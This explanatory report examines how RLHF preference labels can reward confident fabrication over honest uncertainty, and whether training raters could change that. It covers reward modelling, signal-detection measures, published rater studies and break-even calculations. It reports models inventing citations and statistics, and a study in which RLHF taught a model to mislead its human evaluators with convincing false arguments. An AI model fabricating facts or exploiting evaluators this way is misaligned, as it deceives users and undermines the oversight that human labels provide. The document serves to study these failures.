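# Can training human raters reduce the reward for confident fabrication in preference data?

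## Why preference labels can reward an invented answer

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next words across a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but gives it no particular leaning towards useful or honest answers. During post-training, developers push it towards the answers they want. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people called raters read pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which is better. Technical papers often call raters labellers or annotators. Each recorded choice is a preference label.

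Preference training goes wrong when raters favour confident fabrication (an invented claim stated as fact with no sign of doubt) over honest uncertainty (an answer that declines or marks doubt because the model does not know). Suppose a user asks for the 1970s paper that first measured how fast lichen grows on the gravestones of one small island. A model produces two answers. One cites a paper that does not exist, complete with two authors, a title, a journal, a year and a page range. The other reads "I could not confirm this." A rater who picks the citation labels an invented source as better than an admission of ignorance, and the model is trained on that label whatever the rater intended.

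### How a choice between two answers becomes a training signal

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback into four steps. Raters first rank possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then uses the results to build a reward model, which can score any new output, and finally uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that score well. Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train on the labels without a separate reward model, but they depend just as much on the raters.

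*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes a common layout in which the rater marks a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Other programmes use an even number of levels so that the rater cannot choose a tie. Anthropic's early work used eight levels, but the developers reduced each rating to A or B before training. The training data therefore didn't record whether a rater found the invented citation slightly better or far better.

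Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a format in which each example contains a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. The format has no field for the rater's reason or for whether a cited paper exists. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative.

To make a reward model, developers usually take a pre-trained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a part that produces a single number. They then fit that number to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier text of Lambert's book, starts from the assumption that each item has a hidden positive strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of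 both strengths. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes the one that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives as the prevalent approach:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when A leads by two.

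To fit the reward model, the developer starts with the raters' recorded choices and adjusts the model's scores to make those choices as probable as possible. Each label raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, with larger changes when the model had given that choice a lower probability. If 70% of raters shown the lichen pair chose the invented citation, and the reward model fitted that pair exactly, the citation would score higher than the other answer by the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85 points.

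Two features of the formula matter for fabrication. First, it fixes only the differences between scores, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, so the scale has no zero that marks where acceptable answers begin. Second, it allows for random errors by raters but not for a bias they share. Random errors shrink the gap between two answers' scores, but the better answer still scores higher as long as raters err less than half the time. If most raters favour precise-looking citations, however, the fitted scores will count that kind of precision as quality, and collecting more labels from the same raters will only make the estimate of that mistake more exact.

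In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards whatever scored well. Raters don't see most of these answers, so the reward model has to apply what it learned from a limited set of pairs to questions outside that set. If it was fitted to many pairs in which a full citation beat an admission of doubt, it may well score full citations highly on questions about law or medicine too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a related weakness, which is that developers fit the reward model to predict comparisons but then use it to train another system, and this mismatch can produce poor behaviour. The size of these effects in a given model depends on how often such pairs occur and on how many raters notice an invented citation, since those raters' labels reduce the reward for inventing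 one.

### Where human labels still count in 2026

When developers first trained models this way, human raters were the only workable source of feedback. Lambert says this changed as models improved and machine-made data became far cheaper. A developer can now get a training signal from human labels, another AI model's labels, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, *The RLHF Book*, assigns preferences to cases "when there is no right answer", such as which poem is better or which explanation is clearer.

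The lichen question doesn't fit this division well. It has a right answer, but a simple automatic check can't reliably confirm it, because a paper that obscure may be missing from the databases a program would search. Questions like this are likely to go to a rater.

Current documents from the laboratories confirm that raters still do this work, but give little detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, states that the company hires workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also refers to reinforcement learning graders that may be language models or fixed rules. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists human-preference data alongside reinforcement learning data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions synthetic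 data and data created by OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals, but not preference labels.

Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown outside the labs, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The human share of alignment training has probably shrunk at Anthropic. The company writes in *Teaching Claude why* that the vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary chat-based RLHF data. It has since added documents about the model's intended character, fictional stories and examples of careful advice.

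Bai and colleagues, in a 2022 paper that Lambert quotes, did not focus on honesty because they believed that "techniques other than pure human feedback may be more efficient". They may have been right about efficiency, but raters' labels still affect honesty when their instructions leave it out. A rater who compares the two lichen answers for helpfulness alone still rewards either the invention or the admission, and any other honesty training then has to work against that label or alongside it.

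Strong models also still make confident errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also invented factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, although it was more accurate overall. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions across 41 topics that the model must answer from memory. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. These results don't show that preference labels caused the errors, because the models went through many kinds of training.

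### Three causes of a wrong label

A label can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. Coyne separates three roles that a rater might play: extending the designers' own judgement to new cases, supplying evidence about some fact, or exercising a kind of authority on behalf of the public. A rater in the third role who prefers a warmer tone is hard to call mistaken. But whether the lichen paper exists is a matter of fact, and a rater's verdict on it is only as reliable as the rater's knowledge. Coyne therefore argues that developers who want evidence about facts should choose raters for their expertise or other epistemic standing.

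A rater can arrive at the wrong label for the lichen pair in three ways.

The rater may be unable to tell that the citation is false, because its wording contains no clues and the rater knows nothing about lichen. A search may not help either, since a search for a genuine but obscure paper from the 1970s would probably also return nothing. Such a rater needs more knowledge or better tools. The programme could send the item to a specialist, give the rater access to a bibliographic database, or teach reliable cues for telling true statements from false ones, if any exist.

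In other cases, the rater could have found out that the answer was invented but did not check. Perhaps checking the citation against the journal's table of contents would have taken ten minutes, but the rater had only two, was paid by the item, or thought the citation looked fine. Training in spotting falsehoods will do little for this rater. The remedy is for the programme to give raters time and pay for checking, require a search before they choose, and mix in seeded items, which have a known right answer, without announcing them.

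Finally, a rater may know or strongly suspect that a citation is false and pick it anyway, because it looks like an attempt to help, while "I could not confirm this" looks like a refusal. Fact-checking will not change this label, because the rater already has the facts. Raters need an agreed rule that an invented source is worse than no source, and enough practice to apply it in the same way. Lambert gives a reason to expect this kind of problem. Raters are biased towards longer answers, certain formatting and answers that agree with the user, and developers would not think to address some of these biases in the labelling instructions.

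The last kind of rater may not have made an error. If the screen asked only "Which answer do you prefer?", the rater answered truthfully. Coyne contrasts such questions with ones that call on the rater's knowledge, such as whether the output is true, given what the rater knows. Developers who want labels to penalise invention have to ask raters for that, and can hardly blame them for missing a standard that was never set.

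The 2026 position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that labels often represent no genuine preference, particularly on complex and value-laden questions. A rater with no view about lichen citations must still choose an answer. The label alone doesn't show whether the rater improvised a liking for the fuller answer or has a settled belief that users deserve some answer. Clear instructions might easily shift an improvised preference, but they will meet more resistance from a settled belief.

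The three causes also can't be distinguished from the label, because all of them produce the same one. An auditor has to collect more data to tell them apart, or the programme may choose the wrong remedy. Asking raters whether they believe the cited paper exists, separately from which answer they prefer, identifies those who know it doesn't and choose the answer anyway. Logs of searches and time spent help identify those who did not check. Raters who searched properly and still believed the paper existed are the ones who could not tell.

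### Separating better judgement from greater suspicion

If raters flag more false answers after training, they may have become better at telling true answers from false ones, or they may have become more suspicious of every answer. Psychologists would call the first a change in discrimination and the second a change in response bias, which is a general leaning towards one verdict.

Measuring them separately takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of false answers that the rater flags as false. The false-alarm rate is the share of true answers that the rater wrongly flags. The standard measure of discrimination, d' (read "d prime"), combines them:

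d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 40% becomes −0.253, and 10% becomes −1.282.

The formula assumes that each answer seems more or less doubtful to the rater, and that false answers seem more doubtful on average than true ones. The distance between the two averages is d'. The rater flags any answer whose doubtfulness exceeds a personal cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more false answers but also flags more true ones, and it doesn't change d'. A common measure of the cutoff is c, which is minus half the sum of the two z values. A higher c means the rater is more inclined to accept answers as true.

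For example, a rater who flags 40% of false answers and 10% of true ones before training has a d' of −0.253 + 1.282, or about 1.03. The table compares two possible results of training. For each, it gives the share of verdicts that would be correct if half of all answers were false and if one in ten were.

| | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | d' | c | Correct verdicts, half false | Correct verdicts, one in ten false |
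|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 65% | 85% |
| Better judgement | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 75% | 87% |
| More suspicion only | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 69% | 76% |

Both kinds of training raise the hit rate to 60%, so the hit rate alone does not distinguish them. Accuracy can also mislead. The rater who has only become more suspicious improves from 65% to 69% on a test where half the answers are false, but drops from 85% to 76% in ordinary work where one answer in ten is false. That rater's d' is 1.03 throughout.

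The measure, d', assumes bell curves of equal width and needs a fair number of items. If one rater judges 100 false and 100 true answers before training and as many again after it, the standard error on the change in d' is roughly 0.3, so even a real gain of 0.5 would be hard to establish. Pooling results from many raters reduces this error.

Suspicious raters can also make preference data worse by rejecting correct answers. Suppose the lichen paper does exist and the model cites it correctly, while the other answer still reads "I could not confirm this." If raters reject whatever they flag, the suspicious rater rejects the correct citation 22% of the time instead of 10%. Enough labels like that would teach a model to express doubt about things it knows. A test of rater training therefore has to include confident answers that are true.

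Even a large gain in d' reflects only what raters believe about the answers. A rater who flags a citation as invented but still prefers the answer containing it scores a hit and produces the wrong preference label, so the flag and the choice need to be recorded separately.

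## What studies show about raters and confident errors

Most studies since 2023 have found that untrained raters at least sometimes reward confident errors. The evidence on why is more mixed, and the reason matters because it determines what rater training should teach. The three best-known studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now far out of date, such as Meta's Llama 2, so their error rates no longer apply to current models. Their findings about people have probably aged better, and work from 2025 and 2026 partly tests them.

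### How much factual errors count in a quality score

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what a single quality score captures. They gathered 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides), most from four language models and the rest from people. One group of crowd raters checked each text for ten types of error, including refusal of a reasonable request, repetition, irrelevance and factual error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

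The researchers then used the errors to predict the quality scores with a Lasso regression, which shrinks the weights of weak predictors to zero. Each error's weight is the expected drop in score when that error is present. Six of the ten errors had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest weight, while factual error and inconsistency with the prompt had much smaller ones.

The regression's weight for factual error depends on the crowd raters' own marks, and raters agreed much less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 versus 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). If raters miss many errors, the regression will understate how much errors matter to people who notice them. The small weight could mean either that raters don't care about false claims or that they didn't notice them, so it doesn't establish that raters mind a refusal more than a falsehood.

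An attention check in the same experiment gives another reason for doubt. The researchers sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different prompt. Raters marked more factual errors in these misplaced answers, even though a mismatch with the prompt does not make an answer false and the researchers had told them to judge facts in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form a general impression, which then affects how they judge each separate error.

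### Assertive and cautious versions of an answer

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way". They collected 1,500 outputs, including some that varied the complexity of the language instead of the tone. Crowd raters again marked errors, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Because the tone instruction might change how many errors the answers contained, the researchers also annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

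| Version of the answer | Marked by crowd raters | Marked by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No tone instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. In signal detection terms, an assertive tone seems to make raters need more doubt before they call an answer false. The published rates can't confirm this because they don't show separately how often the crowd flagged true answers and how often it flagged false ones.

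The authors' labels are not a perfect reference either, because the authors knew what they were testing and say the labels are not strictly unbiased. If they spread the 300 examples evenly over the five versions, each version had about 60, and 12.5% of 60 is fewer than ten answers. The rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could plausibly be chance, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large for that.

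A third group of raters scored how assertive each answer sounded. These scores correlated strongly with rated quality (0.68), but that may be because better answers sound more assertive, not because raters reward assertiveness. Comparing answers written under different tone instructions doesn't separate these explanations, because the instructions changed more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater might mark that answer down because the recipe is missing. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would have to keep every claim in an answer fixed and change only the words that express doubt or certainty.

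One of the study's smaller findings is more encouraging for training. Raters who had just checked an answer for errors gave quality scores that matched those errors more closely than other raters' scores did. Some of this is probably raters staying consistent with their own earlier marks. Still, it suggests that directing raters' attention to errors can change how they judge quality, even if they learn no new facts.

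### Raters penalise hedges but don't reward added certainty

In the tone experiment, cautious answers had the lowest average quality scores, while assertive answers scored only slightly better than those with no tone instruction. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a similar asymmetry in actual preference data.

Researchers searched four public datasets used to train an open reward model for phrases that weaken a claim ("I think it's") and phrases that strengthen it ("I'm certain it's"). Weakening phrases appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengthening phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), the opposite of what we would expect if raters liked displays of certainty. In direct comparisons, texts with weakening phrases won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with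 strengthening phrases. Plain texts also did slightly better than texts with strengthening phrases.

These differences are small and correlational. A phrase search can't show whether a hedge was warranted or whether the hedged text was worse in some other way. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so some labels may not reflect a human choice.

A separate experiment helps explain why plain wording does so well. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI system's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often as on those that expressed certainty. People apparently take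 the absence of doubt as a sign of confidence.

Zhou and colleagues' evidence suggests that raters don't prefer boastful language, so training them to resist phrases like "I am 100% certain" would correct a bias they don't have. It would also miss the invented lichen citation, which contains no boast. Training should instead teach raters that a plain statement already implies knowledge, and that an answer which admits doubt can deserve the better mark. Raters also need to learn when it does, so that they don't reward every hedge. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to recognise a bias against uncertainty, but they didn't test such training.

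In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues took 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. They had an AI model mark which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, then compared these marks with the visitors' votes on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. More confident statements scored 0.10 and greater factual correctness 0.11. Acknowledging limits or uncertainty scored −0.05, as did refusing to answer.

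The positive score for confidence may not conflict with Zhou and colleagues' result. When one answer hedges and the other is plain, the plain answer is more confident, so a penalty on hedging would also show up as a preference for confidence. All these scores are modest, including the higher ones for longer answers (0.16) and more structured formatting (0.17), and the method can't separate the effects of overlapping traits on visitors' votes.

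Findeis and colleagues also compared expert and non-expert raters on another dataset. Both groups favoured longer answers, but the experts did so less. The experts' scores for this preference were 0.30 and 0.32, while both sets of non-expert labels scored 0.37. Hiring experts may therefore weaken a stylistic preference without removing it.

### Tone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right

Raters cannot rely on tone to spot errors, because models often give wrong answers without hedging. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of the models' wrong answers, though it classed only 2.1% of wrong answers as assertive. The models did hedge more often on wrong answers than on right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), so a hedge is some evidence of error. In the study, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

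An answer's wording gives raters only weak evidence of whether it is correct. In the study, wording separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A rater who trusted every unhedged answer would accept most of the errors, and one who rejected every hedged answer would also reject many correct ones.

An answer's wording is also a poor sign of whether the model was internally sure. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, used human ratings of how assertive texts sounded to build an automatic measure of assertiveness. They compared the tone of a model's explanations with its internal certainty, an estimate of how likely the model took its answer to be. People's ratings of assertiveness correlated only weakly with that estimate, and the explanations were markedly too assertive when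 internal certainty was low. A rater can therefore judge an answer's tone accurately and still learn little about what the model knows.

### Wrong answers can become more convincing

Raters' mistakes are more worrying if a model can learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by comparing people's judgements of a model before and after reinforcement learning.

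The question-answering part of the study used 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Each evaluator saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They learned the interface from warm-up examples. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

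The researchers trained the model against two reward models, neither of which was designed to encourage deception. One imitated the judgements of people who had evaluated arguments about such passages without a time limit, and the other was trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after | All judgements wrong before | All judgements wrong after |
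|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |

The model barely became more accurate under either reward, but evaluators approved its answers more often, by 6.0 percentage points under the task-specific reward and 9.4 under the other. Their error rate also rose in both cases, which would not have happened if they had only approved more correct answers. Under the task-specific reward, they ended up wrong more often than right.

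The model's false arguments became more convincing after it was trained. The original model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics on the economic benefits, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' worse performance well, since they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The decline also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, since 71% of evaluators did worse under the task-specific reward and 76% under the Chatbot Arena reward. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

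The three-minute time limit probably made the evaluators less accurate, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which few people could read in that time. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time or more skilled evaluators would change their result, and their warm-up examples were not training in how to spot false arguments. The study therefore doesn't show that rater training would fail.

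The study does show that raters' ability to catch errors depends partly on the answers they are rating. Evaluators caught 59.0% of the wrong answers before the model's task-specific training and only 34.9% afterwards, although the evaluators had not changed. The benefit of training raters on one model's mistakes could therefore shrink once the next model has learned from those raters' labels.

The model in this experiment always had to pick an answer. The experiment therefore didn't test the other half of the lichen problem, which is how evaluators choose between an invented answer and an admission of doubt.

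### Recent experiments with refusals and hedges

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied how people rate AI answers and refusals. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote true and deliberately false answers to the same general-knowledge questions, and 599 participants each saw 18 responses. Some participants saw only answers, while others saw two or four refusals among the 18. They rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5 and also rated the accuracy of the answers.

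Participants were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. True answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones. True and false answers together scored about 1.9 points higher than refusals, which puts a false answer roughly 1.6 points above a refusal. A refusal lowered satisfaction about three times as much as a false answer did, compared with a true answer.

Participants also rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, which the researchers take as evidence that satisfaction and perceived accuracy are separate judgements. They probably are, but the averages don't show that people knowingly preferred falsehoods. The false answers scored about 3.1 out of 5 for accuracy, above the midpoint, so many participants may have believed many of them and had a sensible reason to prefer them to no answer.

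The researchers also skipped obscure topics, so a good system should be able to answer the questions. Refusing to answer an ordinary question about health or geography is a failure, unlike saying "I could not confirm this" about an untraceable lichen paper. The experiment may therefore overstate how much people dislike justified doubt.

Some of Nahar and colleagues' results are more favorable to refusals. When refusals were rare, adding a short reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but it made no significant difference when refusals were twice as common. Participants who met refusals also rated the system overall no lower than those who met none. People seem to tolerate a system that sometimes refuses, even though they dislike each refusal. Preference labels apply to individual responses, so they are likely to reflect that dislike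 but not people's tolerance of the system overall.

People can also object strongly to a confident error once they know about it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, who said that low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable, while high confidence in a wrong answer would damage their trust. One said such an error would probably make him stop using AI. The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematics or medical question, usually with a mark of confidence or a list of sources. These additions slightly changed how participants saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared when they learned whether the answer was correct.

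That result suggests that signals of confidence have most influence on people who don't know the facts. Giving preference raters the time and tools to check answers might therefore reduce the reward for confident fabrication, even without teaching them about tone. But Warren and colleagues measured impressions of a chatbot and didn't ask participants to choose between a wrong answer and an honest refusal.

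Hedges change what people accept, whether or not the hedges are accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that when people worked on a task with an AI partner, their acceptance of its wrong moves fell from 59% to 34% if the experimenters attached hedges to exactly those moves. When the hedges came from the AI's own uncertainty, they fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Acceptance then dropped by 15.8 points on the flagged errors and by 18.4 points on correct moves overall. Neither drop was statistically significant, and they give no sign that people had become better at telling right moves from wrong ones. People appear to treat a hedge as a general reason for caution, which helps only when the system hedges where it is wrong.

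The meaning of a hedge also varies by language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had bilingual participants decide whether to rely on an AI system's answers in English and in another language (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*). The same people were more likely to ignore an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English. Models also hedge more in Japanese, so Japanese readers may reasonably treat some hedges as politeness. A labelling programme that translates its English training examples word for word could therefore teach raters a different standard.

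All these experiments used prepared material, and evidence from ordinary rated conversations is thin. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 cases, of which only 12 contained factual claims. Nine of the 12 had at least one error, such as invented book titles credited to real authors. Users didn't always notice the errors, and in two cases they picked the option with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, caught the model inventing things. The sample is too small to estimate how often raters reward fabrication, but it suggests that many preference labels have nothing to do with facts.

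The 2026 experiments provide good evidence that people dislike refusals, but only partly explain why. None of them trained people to value justified doubt and then measured their choices.

### Reward models can exaggerate what raters prefer

Reward model training may add to raters' bias by turning a slight preference against hedging in the labels into a heavy penalty. Zhou and colleagues also tested the open reward model trained on the datasets they had searched. They gave it questions about capital cities, with phrases of certainty or doubt as the responses. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged wording would mean that raters choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. The preference in the labels was much weaker, and would correspond to a gap of a few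 tenths of a point at most. The comparison is rough, because the test responses were fragments and the texts in the datasets were full answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models directly with people and found a similar exaggeration for other features. Four reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers more than human raters did. Language models acting as judges also exaggerated human preferences, especially for vagueness and flattery. Replacing human raters with AI judges would therefore not easily solve the problem.

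Developers can try to correct the reward model itself. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in an added expression of uncertainty, which is close to the clean comparison that the earlier tone experiment lacked. It describes a bias against uncertainty as common in models trained on preferences. The researchers found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates hedged from direct wording, and used it to reduce the bias. Every model they tested then gave more credit to hedges on wrong answers and became more accurate when the correct answer was the hedged one. A correction like this could remove much of the penalty on "I could not confirm this" without retraining raters, but it would not help the reward model determine whether the lichen paper exists.

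## Calculating how much rater accuracy must improve

Training raters to catch more fabrications may not be enough, because preference training still rewards fabrication if raters prefer a fabricated answer to an admission of doubt more than half the time. The calculation below estimates how accurate raters must be to remove that reward. No study has measured all the inputs, so every value here is an assumption chosen for illustration, which a programme could replace with measurements of its own raters.

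### The break-even point

Suppose raters compare a confident answer with an abstention such as "I could not confirm this." Some of the confident answers are true and the rest are inventions. Four probabilities describe what the raters do:

- h is the chance that a rater spots an invention. It takes several values below.
- f is the chance that a rater wrongly suspects a true answer, assumed to be 0.05.
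- a is the chance that a rater chooses a confident answer that raised no suspicion, assumed to be 0.95.
- b is the chance that a rater chooses a confident answer despite suspecting it, assumed to be 0.10.

An invention can win because the rater misses it, or because the rater suspects it and picks it anyway. Its chance of beating the abstention is therefore

q = (1 − h)a + hb

and a true answer's chance is

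t = (1 − f)a + fb

With these assumptions t is 0.9075. If raters spot 30% of inventions, q is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.695.

Now assume that the reward model cannot tell a true citation from an invented one, so it gives both the same score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when something affects raters' choices but is invisible to the reward model, the fitted scores rank answers by their average chance of winning. Here the invisible factor is whether the answer is true. If the language model has a probability c of being right, its confident answers win this share of comparisons:

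ct + (1 − c)q

Answering is better than abstaining when the result exceeds 0.5. At h = 0.3, even an answer that is certain to be fabricated wins 69.5% of the time, so guessing is always better. At h = 0.6, q falls to 0.44 and abstaining is better only when c is below about 0.13, so a model with a 20% chance of being right would still gain by guessing. At h = 0.8, the threshold for c rises to about 0.36.

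Abstaining is never the better-rewarded choice unless q is below 0.5, which requires h to exceed (a − 0.5)/(a − b), or about 0.53 here. Reaching that threshold is hard. If f stays at 0.05, raters' discrimination (d') must rise from about 1.12 at h = 0.3 to 1.72, and to 2.49 for h = 0.8.

Even raters who spotted every invention would raise the threshold only to about 0.5. For comparison, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an exam scoring rule that penalizes mistakes. If a correct answer earns one point and mistakes and blanks both earn zero, any chance of being right makes guessing better than leaving a blank. To make guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence, a mistake must lose three points, and for 90% it must lose nine. In preference data, a true answer gains t − 0.5 relative to an even contest and an invention loses 0.5 − q. At h = 0.8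 the gain is about 0.41 and the loss is 0.23, equivalent to an exam penalty of only 0.56 points. The loss can't exceed 0.5, so as long as raters nearly always choose true answers, the penalty can't go much above one point. A developer who wants a model to answer only when it is 90% sure will need something besides accurate preference labels.

### Changing what raters choose

Training could also change which answer raters pick once they are suspicious, or how readily they pick confident answers in general. The table compares these changes with better detection. The last column gives the reward gap for known answers, ln(t/(1 − t)), which is how much higher answering scores than abstaining on questions the model always gets right.

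| Change | h | f | a | b | q | Abstaining pays when c is below | Reward gap for known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.695 | Never pays | 2.28 |
| Raters never choose a suspected answer | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.665 | Never pays | 2.23 |
| Better detection | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 2.28 |
| Much better detection | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 2.28 |
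| More suspicion only | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| Raters choose fewer confident answers | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Lowering b alone does not reverse the incentive at h = 0.3. Even if raters never chose an answer they suspected, an invention would win 66.5% of the time, because raters fail to suspect most inventions. A rule against choosing suspected answers becomes more useful as detection improves. At h = 0.6, cutting b from 0.10 to zero raises the threshold from 0.13 to 0.23. The rule would matter far more in a programme whose raters often recognise inventions and choose them anyway. If h and b were both 0.6, an invention would win 74% of comparisons, and lowering b to 0.10 would reduce that to 44%.

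Lowering a would favour abstaining without any improvement in detection, but it would also weaken the reward for giving known answers. If raters chose unsuspected confident answers only 60% of the time, abstaining would earn more reward whenever c was below 0.4, but the reward gap for known answers would fall from 2.28 to 0.30. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses a form of reinforcement learning in which training multiplies the odds of a response by the exponential of its reward, scaled by how hard the developer optimises. At a scale of one, a gap of 2.28 multiplies the odds of answering by 9.8, while a gap of 0.30 multiplies them by only 1.35. The developer could scale up all the rewards to compensate, but that would also strengthen every other preference in the reward model, including unwanted ones.

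The row for suspicion alone shows that the threshold can't be the only target. The raters in that row discriminate no better than at the start and have only shifted their response bias towards doubt, yet their threshold of 0.17 is higher than the 0.13 that better detection achieves. The last column shows the resulting loss.

### When the reward model can recognise an invention

Reward models can tell true from false to some extent on many questions, so the assumption that they cannot is too strong there. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having reward models pick the one accurate answer out of four. The leading models succeeded on roughly 67% to 87% of the factual items, against 25% for guessing. However, two language models had labelled the answers for accuracy, and the benchmark kept only those on which they agreed. It probably contains few facts as obscure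 as a 1970s paper on lichen.

Suppose instead that the reward model detects every invention and reproduces the raters' win rates exactly. The raters' labels would still determine an invention's score, which would be 0.82 points above an abstention's at h = 0.3 and 0.24 points below it at h = 0.6.

Shapira and colleagues derived the condition for this case, but for models that agree with a user's false beliefs. Under light optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if its average log odds of winning are positive. If c is the share of confident answers that are true, abstaining meets this condition when c is below about 0.10 at h = 0.6 and below about 0.30 at h = 0.8. These thresholds are slightly lower than before, and raters still have to spot more than 53% of inventions for abstaining to be favoured at all.

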